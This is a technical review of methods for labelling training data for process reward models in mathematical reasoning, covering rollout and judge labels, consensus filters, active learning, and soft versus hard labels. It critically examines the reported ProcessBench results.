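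Universal-PRM-7B has a ProcessBench F1 of 74.3 in the comparison in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 0.8 points above the released Qwen PRM of the same size. AURORA's developers tested their model with and without the correct answer, and it scored 74.3 with the answer and 73.7 without. The 74.3 in *GenPRM* therefore appears to be the score with the answer supplied, which ordinary PRMs do not receive. Without the answer, the lead over the Qwen PRM shrinks to 0.2 points, too little to mean much. The lower score is more relevant because people usually need a PRM when they don't know the answer.

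The 0.6-point difference measures how much the answer helps the finished PRM. Testing whether reverse verification improved training would require a second PRM trained without the answers.

An experiment by Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, gives a rough idea of how much work remains once the answer is known. They marked every step as correct in solutions with a correct answer. For solutions with a wrong answer, they tried several ways of choosing the error's position and trained a PRM on 40,000 examples for each. Random positions gave an F1 of 23.5, and using rollouts to find the first error gave 40.7. A known answer shows with little computation that an error exists, but most of the useful information is in the error's position. The 17-point gap probably overstates the value of the rollouts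 somewhat, because random positions are actively misleading.

Han and colleagues also proposed checking the steps where the solving model's uncertainty rises most before checking the others. This method scored 40.3 and, in a test on 1,500 solutions, required checking 52% fewer steps. It does not add a second check on the labels.

### Relative progress

Zhao and colleagues kept both rollouts and a judge but changed how each produces its labels. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, they sampled up to 2,048 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct then generated 128 continuations per step for problems solved less than 10% of the time, 32 for those solved at least 90% of the time, and 64 for the rest.

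The extra continuations reduce underestimation on hard problems, but with hard labels they would also increase overestimation. Zhao and colleagues counter this by labelling a step according to how much it changes the success rate. If m_t is the share of successful continuations after step t, the label is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_t / m_{t-1} \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

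Suppose 75% of continuations succeed when started before a wrong step and 25% when started after it. The hard label is 1, because some continuations repaired the error. The ratio is 0.33, so the new rule marks the step wrong. The rule still mislabels a correct step if every continuation from it fails, as in step 2 of the coin problem, because the ratio is then zero.

The ratio also introduces errors because both success rates are estimates. If the true rate is 30% before and after a sound step, and each estimate uses 64 continuations, the ratio falls below 0.8 by chance roughly one time in five. Another error can arise at the first step, because its starting rate comes from the general model that wrote the solutions, while the rate after it comes from the specialised mathematics model. The mathematics model is probably stronger, which would raise the ratio and could hide an error in that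 step.

With the 0.8 threshold, Zhao and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter PRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. They compared seven versions of the rule on ProcessBench itself, some using the difference between the two rates instead of the ratio. The other six scored between 72.3 and 74.3, and requiring a ratio of at least 1.0 did worse than hard labels. Picking the best of seven results on the test set tends to exaggerate the gain, so the real benefit is probably less than two points.

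### Checking the judge with executed code

The judge is QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that Duan and colleagues also used for labelling. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short Python program to check the step. Software runs the program and returns the output to the judge. Finally, the judge identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. According to the 2025 version of *GenPRM*, when the output contradicted the analysis, QwQ-32B reconsidered until the two agreed.

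Executed code is good at catching calculation errors. In the coin problem, one line of Python shows that C(7,2) is 21, and a slightly longer program could list every way of sharing the coins and count them. These results don't depend on a language model's arithmetic. But the judge writes both the analysis and the program, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. If it wrongly assumes that a child may get no coins, the program will count distributions that the problem doesn't allow. Code is also less helpful for a step in a proof, where there may be nothing to compute. And because the judge resolves any conflict between its analysis and the program's output, it can dismiss a correct output.

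The last stage is an agreement filter that, like Qwen's, discards whole solutions. It removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

Every solution that survives the filter has identical rollout and judge labels, so the PRM trains on the judge's labels whichever rollout rule is used. If the comparison of rules also used the filter, as it presumably did, the ratio rule achieved its two-point gain by improving the choice of solutions, without changing their labels. The rules may also have kept different numbers of solutions, which Zhao and colleagues do not report.

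They also don't report results for a PRM trained on the unfiltered data, so their ablations don't measure the filter's effect. The ablations do show how much the PRM gains by writing out its reasoning. Unlike the PRMs in the Qwen experiments, this one writes an analysis and code before each verdict. The first five rows below come from one trained model that averages eight attempts.

| What the PRM writes before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
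|---|---|
| Analysis and code, code executed | 80.5 |
| Analysis and code, code not executed | 79.9 |
| Analysis only | 79.3 |
| Code only, executed | 66.5 |
| Code only, not executed | 61.5 |
| Nothing (a separate PRM trained only to give verdicts) | 60.0 |

The PRM in the last row learned from the same filtered data as the reasoning PRM, which scored 75.2 with a single attempt. The gap of about 15 points therefore comes from the written reasoning and cannot be due to cleaner labels. Running the code adds 0.6 points over writing the analysis and code without running it. This gain measures how much running code helps the finished PRM. Whether executed code made the training labels more accurate remains untested.

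The PRM also scores lower than its judge, QwQ-32B. In Zhao and colleagues' table, QwQ-32B scores 83.7, while the seven-billion-parameter PRM scores 80.5 and a 32-billion-parameter version scores 82.6, even when both PRMs average eight attempts. Distillation would produce this result, although the filter could still have helped.

### Filtering the judge's reasoning against existing labels

ThinkPRM also writes out its reasoning, but its filter works in the opposite direction, using labels to select explanations. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated the human labels in PRM800K as correct. QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of the same judge, wrote a verification chain for each solution, examining the steps in turn and giving a verdict on each. The researchers kept a chain only if every verdict matched the human label, the format was readable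 and the length was within a set limit.

They stopped at 1,000 chains, which contain about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of PRM800K. On ProcessBench, PRMs trained on these chains scored up to 8 points higher than conventional PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels. As with GenPRM, much of the advantage probably comes from starting with a model that can already reason at length and letting it do so.

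Khalifa and colleagues compared their PRMs with the same models used as judges before training. Training improved all of them, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points on the two olympiad sources. Before training, many of the models' chains contained no usable verdict because the model repeated itself, ran out of space or tried to solve the problem itself. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to finish the task in the right format, so the gain does not measure the effect of the filter.

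Khalifa and colleagues did not train a PRM on unfiltered chains, so the filter's full benefit over no filter is unknown. They did compare it with a weaker filter, which ignores the intermediate verdicts and checks only whether the verdict on the last step matches the correctness of the final answer. The weaker filter kept 128,000 chains and the stricter one 65,000. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on each set and used it to guide a step-by-step search for solutions to MATH problems. The PRM trained on the weakly filtered set did substantially worse despite having about twice the data, though they give the scores only in a chart.

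Checking every step makes it much harder for a chain to pass by chance. On an eight-step solution, a chain with random verdicts passes the weaker filter half of the time but the stricter one only once in 256 times. The stricter filter is much less selective on flawless solutions, because a chain that calls every step correct always passes, however careless its reasoning. It also accepts correct verdicts reached for bad reasons, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some such chains may remain.

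Because the verdicts have to match human labels, the filter can catch mistakes from the judge's own training that extra prompts to the same judge often miss. But it needs human labels, and it will reject a correct verdict wherever the labeller was wrong. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using rollout labels where no human labels exist, but they did not test this. The method would then be another filter that keeps only labels on which rollouts and a judge agree, and it would probably discard many of the same hard problems.

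## ActPRM: asking for labels only where the model is uncertain

A filter discards labels that the developer has already paid for, and the filters described so far tend to discard hard problems. ActPRM, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead chooses which solutions to label. It is a form of active learning, in which a model's current state determines which examples get labels. The PRM scores each unlabelled solution, and training skips those with confident enough scores. The judge, QwQ-32B, labels the rest, and the PRM trains on them.

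### Many heads on one backbone

A single score per step doesn't reliably show where a label would help, because a PRM can be wrong even when its score is close to 0 or 1. ActPRM therefore produces several scores for each step. A language model, called the backbone, turns the problem and the solution so far into a list of numbers. Up to 32 small classifiers, called heads, each convert those numbers into a probability that the step is correct. The backbone does nearly all the computation and runs only once, so using 32 heads takes little more computation than using one.

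Heads that learn from the same labels can become almost identical, and their agreement would then not indicate certainty. Duan and colleagues therefore add a loss term that penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The term keeps the heads apart indirectly, because their starting weights differ. The labels outweigh the penalty where the training data contain many similar steps, so the heads converge there, but where such steps are rare the starting weights still influence the scores and the heads disagree.

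Let p̄ₜ be the mean of the heads' scores for step t, and sₜ their standard deviation. A solution goes to the judge if, at any step up to the first predicted error,

$$\max(\bar p_t,\ 1-\bar p_t) < 0.95 \quad \text{or} \quad s_t > 0.005$$

The left-hand test measures confidence in either direction, so a mean of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence that the step is wrong. Steps after the first predicted error do not affect the decision.

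Suppose a PRM with four heads scores the coin solution from earlier, in which step 3 contains the arithmetic error. The scores are invented.

| Step | Scores of the four heads | Mean | Confidence | Spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.981, 0.982, 0.984, 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.0016 | passes both tests |
| 2 | 0.955, 0.965, 0.975, 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.0112 | fails on spread |
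| 3 | 0.118, 0.119, 0.121, 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.880 | 0.0016 | fails on confidence |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | not tested |

Either failure alone sends the whole solution to QwQ-32B. If the heads had agreed closely on step 2 and all scored step 3 at about 0.02, the PRM would already have located the error with confidence, and training would have skipped the solution.

A solution gets labels if even one step is uncertain, so long solutions are more likely to get them. If each step passes both tests 95% of the time, independently of the others, every step passes in 66% of eight-step solutions and 36% of 20-step solutions.

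### Low confidence and disagreement

Step 3 in the table fails because every head gives it about 0.12. Statisticians call this uncertainty within the prediction aleatoric. It can mean that the step is ambiguous or that similar steps in the training data had conflicting labels. Step 2 fails because the heads' scores differ too much, although each head rates the step as probably correct. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and it usually means that the PRM was trained on too few similar steps.

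More data should reduce disagreement between the heads, but it may not raise low confidence. Suppose a judge randomly labels 20% of correct steps of a certain kind as wrong. With enough data, every head will score such steps at about 0.8. The heads then agree, but the steps still fail the confidence test, so ActPRM keeps requesting labels that will not raise the score. The test gives the same result whether a step needs more labels or more accurate ones.

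### Half the labels for the same score

Duan and colleagues tested the selection rule on a pool of 100,000 solutions. They labelled the whole pool with QwQ-32B so that they could compare the rule with full labelling.

| Labels used for training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| 50,000, chosen at random | 64.0 |
| 50,000, chosen by ActPRM | 67.3 |
| 62,500, chosen by ActPRM | 68.0 |
| All 100,000 | 67.3 |

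With random selection, doubling the labels from 50,000 to 100,000 added 3.3 points. ActPRM gained the same 3.3 points without extra labels. Its 0.7-point lead over full labelling at 62,500 labels is small enough to be chance, so the safer conclusion is that about half the labels were redundant.

This comparison is better controlled than the one behind Qwen's consensus filter, which had no random subset of equal size. Here the pool, the judge and the number of labels are the same, and only the choice of solutions differs. Because both PRMs learned from the same judge and neither used rollout labels, the 3.3-point difference is not a recovery from label noise.

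In a larger run, Duan and colleagues used the trained PRM to screen 1,061,763 solutions and kept the 563,030 it was uncertain about. QwQ-32B labelled these, and further training on them raised F1 to 75.0. The paper's abstract gives the share kept as 60%, but these counts give 53%. The two stages together used about 624,000 labels, which is 59% of 1,061,763, so the 60% figure may include both stages.

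ActPRM's narrow leads over the released Qwen PRM and Universal-PRM are weak evidence for active selection, because those models were trained on different solutions, with labels from a different judge.

Duan and colleagues also ran a control with 256,000 randomly chosen solutions. The full run with selection used more than twice as many labels, so its final score of 75.0 reflects both the selection rule and the extra data. A fair comparison has to stop that run at 256,000 labels. The pool experiment remains the clearest evidence for the rule itself.

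### What the labels cost

To compare how much computation labelling took, Duan and colleagues estimated how many tokens (word fragments) each rival method had generated. Their estimate for Qwen's filter was more than 2³⁴ tokens, or about 17 billion. Nobody outside the Qwen team can check this figure, because the training data are not public.

The estimate is very sensitive to the number of steps per solution. If a solution has T steps of ℓ tokens each, and K continuations from every step write out the remaining steps, the rollouts generate

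$$K\ell\,[(T-1)+(T-2)+\dots+0] = \frac{K\ell\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With eight continuations and 60 tokens per step, a five-step solution needs 4,800 tokens and an eight-step solution needs 13,440. Over the three million solutions that Zhang and colleagues labelled for their larger experiment, the totals are 14 billion and 40 billion. A small change in an unknown average therefore moves the estimate from below 2³⁴ to more than twice that.

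The mistaken claim noted earlier, that the filter removes 40% of the data, could also affect the estimate here. At that rate, 1.5 million retained solutions would imply 2.5 million originals instead of three million, which would make the estimate about a sixth too low.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the size of the model, so a token from QwQ-32B takes more than four times as much as one from a completer with seven billion parameters, but less than half as much as one from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in Qwen's filter.

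Even so, ActPRM probably used much less compute. If QwQ-32B wrote 4,000 tokens per solution, which is only a guess, its 624,000 labels would have taken about 2.5 billion tokens. Most of the saving would come from replacing rollouts with a judge. Active selection roughly halves the number of solutions the judge labels.

### Uncertainty in the model that wrote the solution

ActPRM measures the PRM's uncertainty. Han and colleagues instead measured the uncertainty of the model that wrote each solution, and used it to choose solutions and to decide which steps to check first.

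They sampled 32 solutions to each of 3,500 MATH problems from each of three small models. For each problem and model, they selected the two most uncertain solutions with a correct answer and the six most uncertain with a wrong one. Labelling these gave the 40,000 training examples for the PRM that reached the F1 of 40.3 mentioned earlier. Another PRM, trained on the same number of solutions labelled in the same way but chosen to be as dissimilar as possible, scored 36.7. They didn't train a PRM on randomly chosen solutions, so the difference may be because uncertainty is a good criterion or because dissimilarity is a bad one.

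For a solution with a wrong answer, their method ranks the steps by how much uncertainty rises from the previous step, then runs continuations from the top-ranked one. It compares the success rate of these continuations with that of attempts starting from the bare problem, weighting both by the completer's confidence. If the continuations have the lower rate, the search stops, and the method labels all earlier steps correct and that step and all later ones wrong. Otherwise it tries the next step in the ranking.

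This search checked about half as many steps as a binary search for the first error and generated 40% fewer tokens. But it had an easier task, because it looks for any step at which success has become unlikely, and most steps after an error meet that condition. When it stops at one of these later steps, it labels the step with the first error as correct.

Han and colleagues take the short searches as evidence that uncertainty locates errors. Across the three models, the search checked between 1.33 and 1.51 steps on average before stopping. Checking steps in a random order could be just as quick. In an eight-step solution with its first error at step 4, the method ranks seven steps, because the first step has no predecessor. If all five steps from the error onwards meet the condition, a random order finds one of them after (7 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 1.33 checks on average. Testing a random order with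 the same rollout check would settle the question. The PRM trained on random error positions does not settle it, because those positions were chosen without that check.

There is a further problem with the uncertainty measure itself. Han and colleagues rescale the probabilities of a solution's tokens so that they sum to 1, giving values z₁ to zₙ, and compute the entropy:

$$u = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \log z_i$$

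ActPRM interprets a high value as low confidence. But entropy is highest when all the values are equal, as they are when the model is completely certain of every token. Ten tokens with probability 1 give u = 2.30, and twenty give 3.00. If five of the ten have probability 0.2, u falls to 2.06. As printed, the formula mainly measures length. If the experiments used it, the method was largely choosing long solutions and checking long steps first. That might still be sensible, since a long step has more room for mistakes, but it isn't a test of uncertainty.

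### When the uncertain steps have the wrong labels

Active selection reduces the number of labels but doesn't make them more accurate. ActPRM gets its labels from QwQ-32B, which scores 81.6 on ProcessBench, so the PRM trains on a fair number of wrong labels.

Selecting uncertain solutions may even raise the share of wrong labels, because steps that are hard for the PRM are often hard for the judge too. Suppose half of a pool is easy and the judge mislabels 5% of it, while the other half is hard and the judge mislabels 25%. Random selection gives 15% wrong labels, but if four fifths of the selected solutions are hard, the share rises to 21%. Qwen's filter has the opposite bias, toward easy solutions.

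In the pool experiment, the benefit of choosing informative solutions outweighed any such increase. But QwQ-32B is a strong judge, so the result may not hold for labels as unreliable as those from rollouts.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied selection with rollout labels, on problems that include images. Part of their work is a simple model of how wrong labels affect training. It represents each step by a vector φ, and an ideal PRM gives the step a probability q of being correct. With cross-entropy loss, a label Y of 0 or 1 produces the gradient (q − Y)φ, which determines how far the label moves the PRM's weights. If the labels are accurate, Y is 1 with probability q, and the expected squared size of the gradient is

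$$\left[q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2\right]\|\phi\|^2 = q(1-q)\,\|\phi\|^2$$

This is largest at q = 0.5, which is the usual argument for labelling uncertain steps. Now suppose each label flips with probability η. The chance of seeing a 1 becomes p₁ = (1 − 2η)q + η. Replacing the original probabilities with p₁ and 1 − p₁ gives

$$\left[p_1(1-q)^2 + (1-p_1)q^2\right]\|\phi\|^2 = \left[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta\right]\|\phi\|^2$$

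For a step with q = 0.95, the bracket is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 with accurate labels. With η = 0.2 it is 0.2 × 0.0475 + 0.2 = 0.2095, more than four times as large. The PRM now makes large adjustments for a step from which it has little to learn, and most of them come from the flipped labels. At q = 0.5 the bracket is 0.25 whatever the value of η. An uncertain step therefore produces about five times the squared gradient of the confident one when labels are accurate, but only 1.2 times as much with 20% flips.

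Li and colleagues interpret the term containing q(1 − q) as signal and the added η as noise. This overstates the damage from label noise, because the supposed signal vanishes at η = 0.25, when labels are still right three times out of four and a PRM can still learn from them. If flips are equally common at every step, the formula also gives no reason to avoid uncertain steps, since the extra noise falls mainly on steps that an ideal PRM would be sure about.

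A PRM trained on flipped labels is no longer sure about those steps, which is a problem for ActPRM. For the step with q = 0.95, the flipped labels pull the score towards p₁ = 0.77, so the confidence test selects the step as uncertain. If more than 5% of labels flip at random, a PRM that matches its labels never reaches 95% confidence on any step, and ActPRM sends every solution to the judge.

That did not happen in the large run, where 47% of solutions passed both tests. QwQ-32B's labels were probably more consistent than that, although an overconfident PRM could produce the same result. But if the judge consistently makes the same mistake, the heads learn it with high confidence and agree with one another, so ActPRM stops requesting labels in those cases.

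### Labels that rest on one success in sixteen

Li and colleagues ran their experiments on VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a public set of 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million labelled steps. Each step has a hard label based on 16 continuations. They trained PRMs on different quarters of the data, starting from InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads text and images. They tested the PRMs on VisualProcessBench, which has human labels for 26,950 steps. Its F1 metric scores each step separately, so the results are not comparable with those on ProcessBench.

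| Solutions used for training | Steps labelled wrong | Average success rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6% | 0.86 | 65.1 |
| Random quarter | 3.6% | 0.86 | 63.4 |
| Quarter with the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 | 64.2 |
| Quarter favouring solutions with both labels | 11.0% | 0.72 | 64.7 |

The last two quarters contain similar shares of steps labelled wrong, but the quarter with higher success rates scored 0.5 points more. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that count as correct only because of one or two lucky continuations, which they say act like flipped labels.

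Their theory supports this by calculating how likely a step's true success rate is to fall below a cutoff, given the number of successes observed and an assumed distribution of true rates. If all true rates are equally likely beforehand and the cutoff is 20%, a step with one success in 16 has an 88% chance of being below it. With eight successes, the chance is about 0.3%. But a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the step is wrong, because a sound step in a hard problem also has few successful continuations. The calculation still counts such a step as unreliable.

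One of the paper's examples shows both cases. In a geometry problem with four answer options, six of the nine steps have exactly one success in 16 attempts and are therefore labelled 1. One of the six assigns one side's given length to another side, so its label is wrong. Another is harmless and only announces that the solution will proceed step by step. A completer that guessed among the options would succeed about four times in 16, so a single success is no evidence that a step is sound.

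To find solutions that are informative and have trustworthy labels, Li and colleagues give each one a Balanced-Information Score:

$$\text{BIS} = \left[p(1-p)+0.05\right]R$$

Here p is the share of steps labelled correct and R is the average success rate of those steps. The geometry solution scores 0.017 because R is 1/16. A solution with four of its ten steps labelled correct, at an average success rate of 0.89, scores 0.258. ActPRM's selection rule has no equivalent of R. However, BIS needs finished rollout labels, so it reduces training time but not the amount of labelling.

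The PRM trained on the top tenth of solutions by this score reached 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random tenth and 65.1 for the full data. With a second base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the results were 64.6 for the top tenth, 62.0 for a random tenth, and 65.6 for the full data. Selecting by this score was clearly better than selecting at random, but its advantage over training on the full data was small and inconsistent.

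Most of the improvement seems to come from including more errors. Among the quarters, favouring solutions with both labels added 1.3 points over random choice, and the full score added another 0.8. Choosing by R alone gave 62.8, worse than random. The quarter with the lowest success rates beat the random one by 0.8 points, despite having more of the suspect labels. In data where fewer than 4% of steps are labelled wrong, extra examples of errors apparently helped more than cleaner positive labels.

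Another result in the paper is more direct evidence against the comparison with flipped labels. Li and colleagues labelled steps with a single success 0 across the full dataset, and F1 fell from 65.1 to 64.3 with InternVL2.5-8B and from 65.6 to 65.3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If most of those steps were wrong, the change should have produced a better PRM. Requiring at least three successes lowered the scores further, to 63.0 and 62.7. They conclude that steps with few successes include both wrong steps that were repaired by luck and sound steps in hard problems, so a stricter rule corrects some labels and makes others wrong.

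## Soft targets, hard labels and the threshold between right and wrong

Li and colleagues changed the number of successes a step needs to count as correct. A developer can also drop the cutoff and train on the share of successful continuations. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared hard labels, which use a cutoff, with soft labels, which use this share. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so it treated both kinds of label as estimates of that potential.

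Wang and colleagues checked the labels against 160 steps from the GSM8K training set that they had marked by hand. With four continuations per step from a fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B, the hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, apparently because the completer recovered from more wrong steps and reached the right answer anyway. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels with more continuations. Yet PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard labels were already good enough. They chose hard labels for convenience, since a language model can learn to predict two special tokens without changes to its design.

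The 86% figure probably overstates the labels' accuracy, because the completer had trained on an enlarged version of the same GSM8K problems. When Wang and colleagues removed the tested problems from a completer's training data, its labels became clearly worse. The figure also has a margin of error of about five points either way, since it comes from 160 steps. On the harder problems of PRM800K, Xie and colleagues found that hard labels were right at most 66.5% of the time, so accurate labels can't explain a tie there.

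### What a count of successes is worth

The argument for soft labels is that they keep the strength of the evidence, whereas a hard label is 1 whether one completion in eight succeeds or four do. Suppose a completer succeeds 50% of the time from sound steps and 5% of the time from unsound ones. One success in eight is then about nine times as likely from an unsound step as from a sound one, while four successes are over 700 times as likely from a sound step.

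The argument against soft labels is that the same number of successful completions means different things on different problems. If the completer succeeds only one time in ten from sound steps, a single success is slightly more likely from a sound step than from an unsound one. A step is either correct or not, but a soft label also reflects how hard the rest of the problem is for the completer. Zhang and colleagues add that giving many fully correct steps labels below 1 makes it harder for a PRM to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

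Soft labels are also imprecise. If V is the true success rate and K the number of continuations, the standard deviation of the label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

For V = 0.5 and K = 8, the standard error is 0.18, so labels of 0.25 and 0.75 are not unusual. Halving the standard error to 0.09 takes 32 continuations. But the errors in individual labels average to zero, so a PRM trained on many similar steps can still learn the true rate.

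Hard labels have a systematic error that more training data will not remove. With eight continuations, a step's hard label averages 1 − (1 − V)⁸, where V is the true rate at which continuations reach the correct answer. A sound step with V = 0.2 gets a 0 in 17% of cases, so its label averages 0.83. An unsound step that the completer repairs a quarter of the time averages 0.90, so a PRM would learn to score the unsound step higher. Soft labels would also put the two steps in the wrong order, averaging 0.20 for the sound step and 0.25 for the unsound one.

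### The Qwen comparison before and after filtering

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on soft and hard labels, with and without their consensus filter. Both PRMs trained on the three million unfiltered solutions had an F1 of 40.2. After training on the 1.5 million solutions that passed the filter, the soft-label PRM scored 49.3 and the hard-label PRM 66.5. The researchers conclude that noise in the unfiltered data had hidden the difference between the two kinds of label.

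Before filtering, the two PRMs' accuracies on errors and on flawless solutions differed by no more than about three points on any of the four sources. On OlympiadBench, for example, both found 13.2% of the errors, and they passed 28.0% and 29.2% of the flawless solutions.

Noise could produce such a tie, but a simpler explanation is that the two PRMs learn to rank steps in roughly the same order, because the average hard label rises whenever the success rate rises. A score of 0.5 from the hard-label PRM corresponds to a success rate of about 0.08, so a soft-label PRM with its cutoff at 0.08 would classify steps in much the same way. The ProcessBench procedure can make this adjustment because it chooses the cutoff after training. Both PRMs also learned from the same steps, since training drops everything after the first step with no successes, and that step is labelled 0 under either scheme.

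Filtering removes noise, but it also changes what the hard labels represent. In every solution that survives, the hard labels match the judge's verdicts, while the soft labels are still success rates. If a sound step had one success in eight completions and the judge approved it, its hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.125. After filtering, the comparison is therefore between verdicts confirmed by a judge and the completer's chances of success. Hard labels would do better in that comparison even if noise had not been masking their advantage before filtering.

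The noise explanation may still be partly right, but this experiment can't show it. A better test would reduce the noise without a judge, for example by running 64 continuations per step, and then compare the labels again.

Zhang and colleagues also used different training losses, cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. If a PRM computes its scores with the usual sigmoid function and gives a wrong step a score of 0.95, cross-entropy corrects it about ten times as strongly as squared error does. They did not train on soft labels with cross-entropy or on hard labels with squared error, so some of the 17-point gap could come from the loss.

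Soft labels did no better than hard labels at picking answers. After filtering, Best-of-8 accuracy was 65.4% with soft labels and 67.2% with hard ones. The paper gives conflicting results for before filtering. A chart shows both at 65.4%, while a table gives 64.4% for soft labels and 65.5% for hard ones.

### How many successes should count as correct?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cutoff for hard labels on the three million unfiltered solutions. With a threshold of 0, one successful continuation is enough to label a step correct, while a threshold of 7/8 presumably requires all eight to succeed. The third and fourth columns below give calculated values for two invented steps, a sound one with a true success rate of 20% and an unsound one that the completer repairs 25% of the time.

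| Threshold | Successes needed | Sound step labelled wrong | Unsound step labelled correct | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17% | 90% | 40.2 | 65.5% |
| 1/8 | 2 | 50% | 63% | 40.2 | 65.3% |
| 2/8 | 3 | 80% | 32% | 39.0 | 65.0% |
| 3/8 | 4 | 94% | 11% | 37.9 | 64.8% |
| 4/8 | 5 | 99% | 3% | 36.6 | 64.9% |
| 5/8 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 35.6 | 64.5% |
| 6/8 | 7 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 33.6 | 64.6% |
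| 7/8 | 8 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 29.5 | 64.4% |

The any-success rule keeps underestimation low but allows a lot of overestimation. Raising the threshold reduces overestimation but increases underestimation. No threshold labels both of these steps correctly, because the unsound step has the higher success rate.

F1 falls steadily as the threshold rises above 1/8, so underestimation seems to have been the more harmful error in these data. The chance of a false error also grows with the number of steps. Suppose a completer succeeds 99% of the time from each of the first seven steps of a flawless solution. At a threshold of 7/8, a single failure among the 56 continuations is enough to mark a correct step as wrong, and this happens in 43% of such solutions. Training then discards the correct steps that follow.

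High thresholds also hide differences between steps on hard problems, where success rates are low. If a sound step has a success rate of 0.10 and an unsound one 0.02, the any-success rule labels them correct 57% and 15% of the time, respectively. A rule that requires all eight rollouts to succeed labels both incorrect almost every time, so the PRM can't learn to distinguish them from these labels.

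Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues recommend the any-success rule. The advice applies to eight continuations, because the rule becomes more lenient with more continuations. Zhao and colleagues, who ran many more, did slightly better with their rule based on relative progress.

### Two experiments that favour soft labels

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue on logical grounds for the any-success rule, which counts a partial solution as correct if any continuation from it reaches the right answer. In their experiment, however, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. The paper gives the same cross-entropy loss for both, so a difference in loss doesn't complicate this comparison as it does Qwen's.

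Their data collection method, OmegaPRM, may explain part of the difference. It uses binary search to find the first error in a solution, stores the continuations in a tree, and searches again only from partial solutions where some continuations succeeded and others failed. Labels between 0 and 1 are therefore likely to be common in the data, and a hard cutoff changes these labels most.

*MM-PRM* (2025) applies the same method to school mathematics problems with images. For each of 500 test problems, its PRMs chose the solution with the highest average step score out of 16. The PRM trained on soft labels chose a correct answer 43.0% of the time, and the one trained on hard labels 34.4%. The solving model alone was right 33.9% of the time, so the hard-label PRM improved accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

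Guessing may be the cause, since half of the 10,000 problems behind the training data are multiple-choice. If a completer guesses among four options after an unsound step, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight guesses will be right, and the any-success rule would then label the step 1. The step's soft label would average 0.25.

The paper instead argues that a sound step in a difficult problem may have a low success rate, so a cutoff would misrepresent it. That is a good argument against high cutoffs, but the any-success rule gives full credit to a sound step with one success in eight, while a soft label gives it only 0.125.

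The two experiments are evidence that soft labels can work better than hard labels for classifying single steps and choosing answers, at least without filtering. Neither experiment tests whether a PRM can locate the first error in a solution.

### Reducing the variance of soft labels

Some developers want a PRM to predict success. Soft labels suit that purpose but have too much sampling error. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, reduce that error without sampling more continuations. They prove that the share of successes has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based only on the continuations from one step. Any improvement therefore requires extra information, which their method, ComMCS, takes from the next step in the solution.

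The success rate after a step equals the average success rate after all the next steps the completer might write. The share measured after the next step is thus a second, noisier estimate of the current rate, and the labelling run has already produced it. Let V̂ₜ be the share of successes after step t. ComMCS replaces it with

$$\tilde V_t = c\,\hat V_t + (1-c)\,\hat V_{t+1}$$

where c is a weight between 0 and 1. With eight continuations per step, the variance is

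$$c^2\,\frac{V_t(1-V_t)}{8} + (1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(1-V_{t+1})]}{8} + \mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1})\right)$$

The last term accounts for some next steps being better than others. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the rates after possible next steps have a standard deviation of 0.2. The original label has a variance of 0.031. With c = 0.9 this falls to 0.026, about what nine or ten continuations would give. The best weight, 0.68, lowers it to 0.021, about what twelve would give. In a simulation by Sun, Li and colleagues, eight continuations typically gave the benefit of about ten.

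With a fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased on average over possible next steps, as long as the same model writes both the solution and the continuations. This was the case in their experiments, which used one fine-tuned model, LLemma-7B, for both. It would not be the case in the Qwen pipeline, where Qwen2.5-Math models continued solutions written by the older Qwen2-Math. Filtering the solutions could also introduce bias, because the next steps that remain may not be typical.

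For any one solution, however, the label is biased towards the next step's success rate. If six of eight continuations succeed after a sound step, but only one of eight succeeds after the incorrect step that follows, setting c = 0.9 lowers the sound step's label from 0.75 to 0.69. This matters little for predicting success, but it partly penalises the sound step for the error after it.

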